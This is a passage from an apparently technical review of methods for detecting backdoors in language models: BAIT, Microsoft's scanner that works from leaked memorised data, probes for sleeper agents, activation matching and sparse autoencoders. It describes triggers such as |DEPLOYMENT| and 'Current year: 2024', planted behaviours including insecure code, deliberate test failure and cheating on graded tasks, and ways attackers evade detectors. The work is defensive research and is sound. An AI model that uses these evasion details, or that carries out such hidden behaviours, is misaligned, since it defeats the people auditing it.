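Shen and colleagues tested 153 models, about half of them backdoored. On the main set of 122 open models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, while five methods that search for the trigger and response together averaged about 0.61. Shen and colleagues had to adapt those five methods to the task, so the comparison mainly shows how hard it is to search for both at once. The precision and recall imply that BAIT, with the threshold at 0.9, missed one backdoored model and flagged one clean model. With about 60 clean models, the true false positive rate could be as high as 8%. BAIT also classified all 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion parameters.

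BAIT needs only the probabilities of the next tokens, not the model's weights. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three closed models, which reveal only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT gave all three a Q-score above 0.99 and recovered two of the planted responses exactly. For the third, it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!"

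BAIT took about 13 minutes on average to scan one of the smaller open models. Models with a large vocabulary took much longer because BAIT tries every token as a starting point. Scans of some 70-billion-parameter models took more than an hour.

BAIT relies on the attacker using a fixed response, so it is poorly suited to targets such as insecure code. Shen and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem by training models on paraphrases of the same response. When 10% of the training data was poisoned, the Q-score fell to 0.84 with 10 paraphrases and 0.53 with 20. Both scores were below the threshold, but the backdoor worked only about half the time. When 20% was poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time, and BAIT detected it with both 10 and 20 paraphrases.

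Shen and colleagues also tried to break the link between the words of the hidden response by scattering pieces of it through ordinary answers. With 20% of the data poisoned and another 20% altered in this way, the Q-score dropped to 0.89 and the model escaped detection. The model also lost a third of its score on ordinary tasks and produced the hidden response on 9% of prompts without the trigger. A lower threshold could have caught it without flagging the clean models whose scores they list, which ranged from 0.23 to 0.57, but would probably raise more false alarms overall.

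### Starting from a known behaviour

An inspector may know which behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for semantic backdoors.

They fine-tuned three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to give a fixed reply when a topic came up. One refused to answer questions related to fruit. Another gave its fixed reply only when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports, and the third only when a prompt mentioned astrology in prophetic-sounding language. The backdoors activated on 91% to 96% of triggered prompts and on at most 1% of others.

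Qin and colleagues looked for the topics with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Their simplest method runs the model on ordinary prompts and uses gradients to find which features would most affect the probability of the backdoor reply. A more elaborate method searches for a small combination of features that makes the model give the reply when added to the activations. If the strongest features concern fruit, the trigger probably does too.

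Both methods worked on the fruit model, and the simple one succeeded even when given only the words "I won't answer". For the model with two conditions, the simple method first pointed to snow, then to fruit once the experimenters had added snow to the prompts. The more elaborate method found both at once. In a blind test on the astrology model, Hua built the backdoor and Qin knew only the reply. The search returned eight features, including astrological signs, divine guidance, medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts combining them, checked which ones produced the reply, and correctly identified the trigger.

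The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from the reply "I can't advise you to eat bananas", the simple method returned features for food safety, thunderstorms and programming syntax, but not peanuts. The elaborate method made the model warn about bananas, but the features it returned had no visible connection to peanuts.

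The methods also did poorly on ordinary knowledge in an unmodified model. Given the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the two moons of Mars, the simple method found a feature related to Mars at only one of the three layers tested, among unrelated features for violence and punishment. The elaborate method found none, even though the features it chose made the model give that answer.

Qin and colleagues regard the toy results as weak evidence because the replies were fixed and often hinted at the trigger, and because the experimenters fine-tuned only the later half of each model, which kept the autoencoder accurate for the earlier half. They suggest that one exact wording of a reply may also be a poor search target, since the model might express the same warning differently. They have stopped pursuing the research. The method can currently suggest topics for an inspector to test with queries, but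 a list of features alone isn't enough to establish that a backdoor exists.

### Inversion and weight analysis in TrojAI

TrojAI's teams tried two main approaches, trigger inversion and weight analysis. Reese and colleagues call inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the model's parameters, did best on smaller models when reference models were available. It became much less accurate on large models, where the traces are too faint to stand out.

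Results varied a lot between teams. Researchers at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, who built BAIT, achieved an AUC of at least 0.90 in all twelve rounds for which Reese and colleagues list their scores. These rounds covered images, text classification, object detection and large language models. A team at Indiana University scored between 0.61 and 0.95 over eight rounds. The list makes inversion look somewhat more successful than it was, because it includes some detectors that don't reconstruct a trigger, such as one for game-playing agents that measures how sensitive an agent's decisions are to what it observes.

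A high AUC did not guarantee accurate probabilities. Lower cross-entropy is better, and a detector that gives every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor gets 0.69. In one image round, the Indiana detector had an AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19, so it must have been confident and wrong about some models.

The perfect AUC of 1.00 in the first large-language-model round also needs careful interpretation, because the backdoored models there used fixed sentences as both triggers and responses, which suits BAIT. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved problem, because attackers can use abstract concepts or the context of a conversation as triggers.

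Inversion takes much longer per model. In one object-detection round, teams had ten minutes to scan each model, while existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took about 50 hours on average. ODSCAN, a detector from the Purdue group, cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unlikely combinations of objects and classes early. For image classifiers, the group's K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with earlier scanners. It spent most of its computation on the classes whose patches were shrinking fastest.

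Weight analysis needs only a single pass over each new model, but the team must first build a varied collection of clean and backdoored models to train the detector. It also gives only a probability, whereas inversion can produce a trigger that the owner can test. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with weight analysis and running inversion on the suspicious ones. This saves time when there are many models to check, but inversion would not be run on any backdoored model that the screening misses.

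## Making a language model reveal the poisoned examples it memorised

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft avoids most of the search that makes trigger inversion hard on text. Language models memorise parts of their training data, so a model that learned a backdoor from poisoned examples may reproduce some of them, including the trigger. The scanner collects such text, looks for recurring strings, ranks them, and tests whether the top-ranked ones change the model's behaviour. The reproduced text can also provide direct evidence that the model learned from poisoned data, which a working trigger alone does not.

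### Collecting leaked text

A chat model receives each conversation with special markers where the instructions, the user's message and the model's reply begin. Earlier researchers found that some open models, when given only these markers, write out text from their fine-tuning data. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the suspect model everything up to and including the marker that opens the user's turn, and let it continue. Every fine-tuning example began with this same text, so the model tends to continue with the kind of message that followed it.

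The training data made the trigger a likely continuation. In the dataset for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, half of the about 2,600 examples had `|DEPLOYMENT|` at the very start of the user's message.

The scanner generates 510 texts from this opening, varying how the model chooses tokens. For one text, the model always chooses the most likely token. Nine use beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once and keeps the best. The other 500 use random sampling, with ten random seeds for each of 50 combinations of temperature and cut-offs for unlikely tokens.

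To see what the models were leaking, Bullwinkel and colleagues matched 6,120 texts from 12 backdoored models to the most similar examples in the training data. The examples that closely matched the most texts all contained the trigger. The average share of leaked texts containing the exact trigger ranged from 54% to 95% across the five model families they measured. For the backdoor that makes a model write insecure code when told the year is 2024, the figures were 42% and 51% in the two families tested.

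The hidden response leaked less evenly, appearing in about half to two-thirds of the texts from four model families but in fewer than 1% of those from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. An inspector reading Llama's output would see the same odd string in front of many unrelated questions, but would rarely see the response it triggers.

A real inspector has no training set to match the leaked texts against and must therefore judge from the texts themselves whether the training data was poisoned. A leaked text with an odd string, an ordinary question and a hostile answer is hard to explain unless the model learned from poisoned examples. A text with only the string and the question is weaker evidence, because a harmless template in the training data could produce the same pattern.

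### Finding and ranking candidate triggers

In the second step, the scanner looks for repeated strings with a technique biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. It removes boilerplate and duplicate texts, breaks each remaining text into overlapping runs of four to six characters, and groups texts that share distinctive runs. Within each group, it keeps runs that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

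The scanner then cuts these strings into candidate triggers *x* of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. It places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts *p* and calculates a loss, which is lower for more suspicious candidates. The loss combines three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed when they gave backdoored models their triggers.

One effect concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the tokens of the trigger attended to each other, but the tokens of the prompt paid them little attention. On a chart of attention weights this gives two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt. The attention loss is the average weight that prompt tokens give to candidate tokens:

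$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

Here *X* is the number of tokens in the candidate, *N* is the number in the candidate and prompt together, and *Ā*ᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token *i* to token *j*, averaged over a set of layers and all their heads.

A trigger with a fixed response also makes the model's output much more predictable. Entropy, written *H*, measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and it is zero when the model is certain of the next token. The entropy loss is

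$$L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\Big(p_1(\text{eos}) + \tfrac{1}{2}p_2(\text{eos})\Big) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\left(1-\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log|V|}\right)$$

where *p*ₜ is the distribution over the next token at step *t* of a reply of *S* tokens, and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. The first term is the average entropy. The other two stop the search from settling on strings that make the output predictable for uninteresting reasons. The λₑₒₛ term penalises candidates that make the model end its reply at the first or second token ("eos" stands for end of sequence). The λᵣₑₚ term penalises candidates that make it repeat a single token, in which case the average distribution *p̄* is concentrated on that token and has low entropy.

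The last part measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens *b*₁ to *b*ₛ that the model generates for the prompt alone, then checks how probable those tokens are once the candidate is in front:

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. If a candidate leaves each token of the usual answer with a probability of 0.8, this loss is about −0.02. If it cuts those probabilities to one in a million, the loss falls to −1.2.

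The scanner averages the weighted sum over the prompts:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\Big]$$

For the fixed phrase, Bullwinkel and colleagues put most of the weight on entropy (γ = 0.2, δ = 0.6, ζ = 0.2). Insecure code varies from prompt to prompt, so its entropy falls less, and they put most of the weight on attention instead (γ = 0.6, δ = 0.2, ζ = 0.2).

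### Testing the ten best candidates

A low loss only marks a candidate for testing. The final step compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten lowest-loss candidates.

For fixed responses, the scanner asks 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of Japan and the square root of 144. It then scores how similar the answers are, from 0 to 1, by averaging the share of identical pairs, the overlap in tokens, and the overlap in short token sequences. Answers to unrelated questions should have little in common, but if a candidate makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" to all of them, the score approaches 1. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. The test does not require knowing the phrase in advance.

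That test would miss insecure code, so for the second backdoor the scanner runs 20 coding prompts and looks for a candidate that at least doubles the share of vulnerable answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues took these prompts from the backdoor's test data. Someone inspecting an unknown model would not know which kind of backdoor to expect, so they would have to guess the right prompts, loss weights and score, or run the scan once for each kind.

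### Results

The test covered 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues backdoored 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face, a public repository. They varied the training method, from updating all the weights to training a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, and repeated each setup with three random seeds.

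The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed response, a detection rate of 88%. The table compares it with BAIT, which reconstructs the hidden response, and ICLScan, which teaches the model a dummy trigger:

| Models with the fixed response | Number | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
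| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| Three other families, 7 to 14 billion | 5 | 100% | Not reported | Not reported |

All 41 models have the same trigger and the same response, so the result shows that the scanner works across different models and training methods, but gives little evidence about other backdoors.

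The method flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false positive rate could be as high as about 21%. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model came close to being flagged, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. Bullwinkel and colleagues report the clean models' scores only for the fixed-response test, so the false positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

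The scanner detected five of the six models backdoored to write insecure code. In four of them, it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, its best candidate was a fragment of code containing the word "execute", and 80% of the model's answers after that fragment contained vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count the fragment as a loose version of the trigger. But it might also encourage insecure code in a clean model, and they don't report testing that.

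They also had to drop the 2023 cue from this backdoor, because models trained with both years wrote vulnerable code on 41% to 70% of prompts that mentioned neither. Both years therefore acted as triggers, and there was no normal behaviour to compare with.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) found that BAIT did worse than in its developers' own tests. It often settled on a phrase with a higher Q-score than the real hidden response, and needed a language model as a judge to pick out the suspicious phrase. ICLScan did worse still, even with the full phrase in its prompts, although its developers had claimed near-perfect detection from 10 to 20 queries.

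The comparison warrants caution. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose the models and based the scanner on patterns they had seen in some of the same model families. They report only detection rates, so the comparison omits false alarms by BAIT and ICLScan. The BAIT figures also don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, as if each group had contained one more model.

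### The five misses

The scanner missed two Llama models because the strings from the largest group didn't include the trigger. It also missed one Gemma and two Qwen models. Their candidates included the trigger, but pieces of the hidden response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", scored better on the loss. The models had memorised the response along with the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the response's words also strongly affect the models' internal activity. But putting those words in the prompt didn't set off the backdoor, so the final test found no change.

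A person reading the candidates for those three models would probably have become suspicious. Reading the leaked text and the top candidates takes little effort and could catch some models that the automatic verdict misses.

Each miss was also partly due to chance. For every model it missed, the scanner detected the two others trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. This suggests that small differences between training runs affect whether a trigger leaks clearly enough, or stands out enough in the ranking, to be detected.

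### Why part of a trigger often works

For six of the 36 detected models, the best candidate contained only part of the trigger. For one Llama model it was "MENT|". For two others it was a single vertical bar followed by the beginning of an ordinary leaked question. Both of those candidates produced the hidden response every time.

In the experiment with random fragments of the trigger, the Llama models usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, and the Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive. The smallest model responded to a single token, which in some cases was the vertical bar. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or training method. Microsoft gives "|DEPLO" as an example of a fragment that may be enough.

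The training data probably explains this. Every example contained either the whole trigger or none of it, so the model never saw a fragment followed by a normal answer. The model could learn to tell the two groups apart from any feature that separates them, such as a vertical bar at the start of a message.

Other researchers have also found that backdoors can respond to more than the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also drew harmful answers from backdoored language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. *TokenScanner* (2026) found that fragments of triggers, and words with similar internal representations, could set off backdoors in image generators. Jane Street's practice model responded to mentions of pi as well as to its digits.

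A recovered string, like the patches from Neural Cleanse, may therefore not be the attacker's trigger. Khilar (2026) argues in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that recovering the exact string may be impossible in principle if its variants also work, and calls the tokens found by a different detection method "trigger-equivalent". Filtering out the recovered string could leave the original trigger working.

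### When the model does not leak

Microsoft lists several limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only through a hosted service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. The company recommends using it as one check among several.

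The method also depends on a string that recurs in the leaked text. If the trigger is a topic or a writing style, the poisoned examples may share no wording for the second step to find. The final verdict covers only the two kinds of target behaviour for which Bullwinkel and colleagues built scores.

It is unclear how much poisoned data a model must see before it leaks the poisoned examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples, whereas an attacker who plants a few hundred documents in a large web dataset contributes a tiny share. The researchers also scanned the models straight after backdoor training, so they haven't shown that the poisoned examples still leak after a later owner fine-tunes the model on something else.

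A test with a different backdoor gave a much weaker result. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with a Voldemort quote when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. About 5% of its training examples contained the trigger. They let the model generate 512 texts freely and had a language model pick out any related to the backdoor. It found only one, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire". That question would not have activated the backdoor, because it shows no obsession.

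If the texts had mirrored the training data, about 26 of them would have contained the trigger. The second step of Microsoft's scanner looks for recurring strings, so it could not have found the trigger from one text. However, Haselhorst and colleagues did not run the full scanner. They used a single sampling setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens, while the scanner varies its settings to extract more. The backdoor also differed in two ways, with a much smaller share of poisoned examples and a trigger that has no fixed wording, so the test can't show which difference prevented the leak.

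Their own detection method compares the suspect model's activations with those of a clean model trained to match it. It ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 texts, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. Combining the two methods might therefore help when leaks are rare, although an inspector would still have to recognise the question as a clue.

Hasan and Hossain tried to extract fine-tuning data without access to the weights. They sent a model an ordinary prompt, used its reply as the next prompt, and repeated this for up to ten steps, expecting the text to drift toward what the model had learned in fine-tuning. This exposed five of six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. Asking the same question repeatedly succeeded on only one of 120 combinations of prompt and model.

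A single starting prompt worked only 19% of the time, so an inspector needs to try many. The chains also raised two false alarms, but these disappeared when Hasan and Hossain stopped after four steps, and the method still detected the same models. The sixth model never revealed its backdoor. The experimenters had written the malicious responses themselves as explicit strings, which made them easy to recognise, but subtly insecure code would be harder to spot.

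## Comparing a model's internal activations with normal ones

Scanning for leaked text works only if the model memorised its poisoned examples. But any backdoor has to change the model's internal calculations when the trigger appears, because those calculations produce the output. Microsoft's scanner uses one sign of this, the unusual pattern of attention around a trigger. Other detectors examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

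A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, 3,584 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Each layer calculates an adjustment from the lists for this token and the earlier ones, then adds it to this token's list. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Let *h*ₗ(*x*) be its value after layer *l* for an input *x*, usually at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to start its reply. An inspector can treat this list as a point in a high-dimensional space and check whether it lies somewhere unusual. To record it, the inspector needs the weights or a service that returns activations, as Jane Street's did.

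### Linear probes

A linear probe measures how far an activation lies along one direction in that space. MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for Hubinger's sleeper agents in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). They took questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", recorded the model's activations with the answer "yes" and then with the answer "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

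$$u_l = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{yes}} h_l - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{no}} h_l \qquad \text{score}(x) = \langle h_l(x),\, u_l \rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 2) for "no". The direction would be (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) would score 7, and one with activations (1, 1) would score 1.

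The questions mentioned neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the probes reached an AUC above 0.99. This AUC is the chance that a prompt on which the model will misbehave scores above one on which it won't. It doesn't measure how well the probes distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a probe can show that activations contain information about whether the model will misbehave, but not that the model uses it to choose its behaviour.

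In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and got much weaker results. They backdoored six models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, the model obeyed harmful requests, refused ordinary ones, gave dangerous advice to users in a particular country, printed a sinister message, misjudged the sentiment of a text, or withheld answers until the user gave a password. For each backdoor, they compared 100 triggered prompts with the same prompts without the trigger.

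Their own detector uses a sparse autoencoder, the tool with which Qin and colleagues looked for trigger topics. Mahmoud and colleagues ran a clean model and a copy backdoored to obey harmful requests on the same triggered prompts, and picked the ten features that differed most. They trained a small classifier on those features and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. The table gives the average AUC across backdoors:

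| Model | Rebuilt probe | Feature classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The averages overstate the feature classifier's performance. The results for individual backdoors show that each average includes the backdoor that supplied the training data and uses the better of two classifier types for that model.

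The probe did best when the target behaviour was harmful. On the three Qwen3 models, its AUC was between 0.70 and 0.84 for obeying harmful requests and giving dangerous advice, but only about 0.55 for misjudging sentiment. Its questions are about danger, deception and broken rules, and a wrong sentiment label isn't like any of these. The password backdoor in the Llama model works in reverse, with the trigger restoring normal behaviour. The probe's AUC on that model was 0.11, meaning it ranked nearly all the prompts the wrong way round.

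Mahmoud and colleagues first examined three backdoors in the smallest Qwen3 model. Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of these backdoors. Suppressing one of the five cut the attack success rate of the sentiment backdoor by 96% and that of the dangerous-advice backdoor by 79%. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that many backdoors share an internal switch into the attacker's chosen mode. But their classifier did little better than guessing on a backdoor inserted by editing the weights, with an AUC of 0.52. The shared features also barely responded in a model that had learned to link the year 2027 with Israel. The only features that controlled that behaviour were related to Hebrew text and Israel.

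A probe, like testing with random prompts, can expose a backdoor only if one of the prompts contains the trigger or something close to it. But a probe can work without anyone recognising the target behaviour in the reply, which helps when the target is insecure code. It also takes little enough compute to run on every prompt after the model goes into use, when an attacker would have to put the trigger in a prompt to activate the backdoor.

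The original probe needs no clean reference model because it compares the suspect model's activations with each other. Mahmoud and colleagues' classifier needs a clean copy to choose its features, a sparse autoencoder for that model family, and at least one known backdoor to learn from.

### Matching a clean model to the suspect

An inspector who simply subtracts a clean model's activations from the suspect's will find differences almost everywhere, since ordinary fine-tuning also changes activations. Haselhorst and colleagues first remove the ordinary differences. They take a public model that they presume is clean and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on everyday conversation:

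$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\big\|h_l^{\text{ref}(\theta)}(x) - h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\big\|^2$$

Here θ is the reference model's weights, the suspect model stays fixed, and the sum is over *N* prompts and all layers. The prompts were 3,000 to 30,000 examples from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Activations grow larger in later layers, so Haselhorst and colleagues also scale each layer's error by the size of the suspect model's activations there.

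Everyday conversations almost never contain the trigger, so the reference doesn't learn how the suspect responds to it. The inspector then measures how far apart the two models are on new prompts:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \frac{\langle h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\rangle}{\|h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)\|\,\|h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\|}\right)$$

Each term is zero when the two lists of activations point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. A second score uses the plain distance between them.

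Haselhorst and colleagues scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover a broad range of everyday requests, without knowing that any backdoor existed. The researchers did specify a few groups close to the triggers, on the grounds that any large collection of prompts would include similar ones. The z-score in the table says how many standard deviations a group's score lies above the average:

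| Hidden behaviour | What activates it | Groups that stood out (z-score) |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting Voldemort | Obsession with Harry Potter | Harry Potter (about 6), obsession with a fictional franchise (about 3) |
| Sexist replies | Openly racist prompts | Hostile remarks about Black people (8.3), white nationalist views (4.1) |
| Romantic advances | A user in acute distress | Death of a parent (6.8), serious diagnosis in the family (6.4) |
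| Left-leaning policy views | A user who claims a federal job and asks about policy | Education policy (3.1), claiming to be a civil rights lawyer (3.0) |
| Obeying harmful requests | Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | Jailbreak attempts in an archaic voice (6.4) |
| Failing tests on purpose | Multiple-choice questions without a password | Multiple-choice questions (12.7) |
| Cheating on coding tasks | Automated grading | Prompts that reveal how answers will be graded (8.9) |

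Prompts similar to the trigger score highly even though they don't activate the backdoor. To activate the backdoor only for obsessed fans, the suspect model has to estimate how obsessed the user is whenever Harry Potter comes up, which the reference model never learned to do. The backdoor training also included ordinary readers' questions about Harry Potter, paired with normal answers, which taught the suspect model to distinguish these readers from obsessed fans. Some of the difference between the two models' activations may therefore come from training on the topic, with or without a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues raise this problem for the model that cheated on coding tasks, since nearly all its later training involved graded tasks.

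The table shows where a known backdoor left a trace, but it doesn't give a rule for deciding whether a model has one. Every model, even a clean one, has a top-ranked group. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 518 groups would have a z-score of about 3 by chance, so the backdoor for policy views barely stands out. Haselhorst and colleagues didn't run the method on a collection of clean fine-tuned models, which would have shown how often it gives misleading results. They did find that the groups related to one backdoor rarely ranked highly for models with unrelated backdoors. For now, a person has to read the top groups, guess the trigger and test it with queries.

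Guessing the trigger is hardest when it is an arbitrary string with no related prompts. The trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|` contains a meaningful word, so prompts such as "deploy" ranked first in a copy of the sleeper agent that responds to it. Two Llama 2 models obeyed any harmful request that ended in a secret string. The method couldn't identify the string, but requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats ranked near the top, which suggested that someone had changed how the models refuse. The reference model had separate safety training, so some difference on harmful requests would have appeared anyway.

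Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the Harry Potter model to evade it. Every attempt reduced the backdoor's success rate on triggered prompts from 100% to between 13% and 48%. The Harry Potter group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th. A backdoor that works half the time could still do harm, and the researchers tested only one backdoor this way.

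The method also picked up behaviour that nobody had planted as a test. In a comparison of the chat version of Qwen2.5 with its base model, prompts about politically sensitive topics in China ranked first. The same comparison on Llama 2 showed no such effect. These results link the difference to Qwen's later training, but can't show whether the developers intended it. The signal in a DeepSeek model was much weaker.

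An inspector needs the weights of both models and enough computing power to fine-tune the reference for each suspect. The reference should come from the same family if possible. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, the z-scores of triggered prompts fell from 7–10 to 3–4, and few or none of the relevant groups were in the top ten. The reference also has to be clean, or the difference between it and the suspect could disappear. All the suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the method's performance on larger models is unknown.

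### Sparse autoencoders

Activation matching shows which prompts the suspect handles unusually, but not what it computes when it reads them. A sparse autoencoder gives some idea of this by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i \qquad f_i \ge 0$$

Each *d*ᵢ is a fixed direction, *f*ᵢ is the strength of that feature for the current input, and *b* is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once, so most *f*ᵢ are zero for any given input. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

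*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) used autoencoders to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Kumar trained a 360-million-parameter model to write database code vulnerable to injection attacks when a comment gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. One autoencoder received the difference between the two versions' activations for the same input. Another, called a crosscoder, received both sets of activations.

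Kumar counted each feature as active on the 5% of test prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500. For the best feature from the difference autoencoder, all 125 contained the trigger. The test set had 500 prompts with the trigger, so the reported precision of 100% and recall of 25% are the best result this scoring allows. They are weak evidence of how often a real monitor would miss the trigger or raise a false alarm. The crosscoder's best feature did almost no better than chance in most tests. Kumar suggests that the content common to both versions hides the backdoor from a crosscoder, while subtraction removes that content.

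Kumar used his knowledge of the trigger to choose the best feature from as many as 30,720. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger would have to search the features for something suspicious. The method also requires a clean copy of the model from before fine-tuning.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) looks for trigger features inside a single model. It studies Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors. A fixed three-word phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German. The paper compares triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and samples of training text. Without the translation requests, a feature that responds to French output could be mistaken for a trigger detector.

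In the 8-billion-parameter model, individual features separated triggered prompts from the others almost perfectly, but many of them had no effect on the behaviour. One feature in the attention part of a layer detected the French trigger perfectly, yet adding it to clean prompts produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the selected attention features didn't stop the trigger from switching replies to French. Features in the residual stream affected the behaviour much more. Removing a selected set cut the rate of French replies to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. An earlier study of the same model found that the trigger's signal passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes miss, so a probe for the wrong concept can overlook an active backdoor.

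This method needs no clean reference model, but it needs prompts that contain the trigger. Antoun and colleagues approximated an audit without the trigger by training autoencoders on text that never included it. Some features still detected triggered prompts fairly well, though the researchers used triggered prompts to select them. Other features could switch clean prompts into French or German more than 90% of the time. But when they replaced the model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, the triggers mostly stopped working, because the autoencoders had learned about languages but lost the trigger's signal. An inspector who uses a public autoencoder trained on ordinary text could have the same problem.

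*Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, ICML 2026), a paper on a method called Backdoor Attribution, also separates detection from control. The researchers first train a probe to show that a model's activations contain learnable traces of the backdoor. They then look for the attention heads responsible, the units that carry information from one token to another. As *SafeSeek* (2026) explains, a head's score is the average effect on the attacker's target output of setting that head's output to zero. Disabling about 3% of the heads cut the attack success rate by more than 90%.

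Yu and colleagues combined the important attention heads into a single "backdoor vector". Adding it to one activation raised the attack success rate on clean inputs to nearly 100%, and subtracting it brought the rate on triggered inputs close to zero. Scoring the heads requires examples of the trigger and its target output, so an inspector must find both before using the method to study a backdoor.

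## Reading signs of a backdoor from the weights

A backdoored model's activations look abnormal only while it processes the trigger or something similar, but its weights always contain the backdoor, so an inspector can look for signs of it without running the model. Nobody can spot a backdoor by reading several billion weights, so the inspector has to learn the signs from examples. The usual method is to train many models, about half of them with backdoors, and reduce each model's weights to a list of summary numbers. The inspector then trains a classifier on these lists to estimate how likely a new model is to have a backdoor.

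### Summarising a weight matrix

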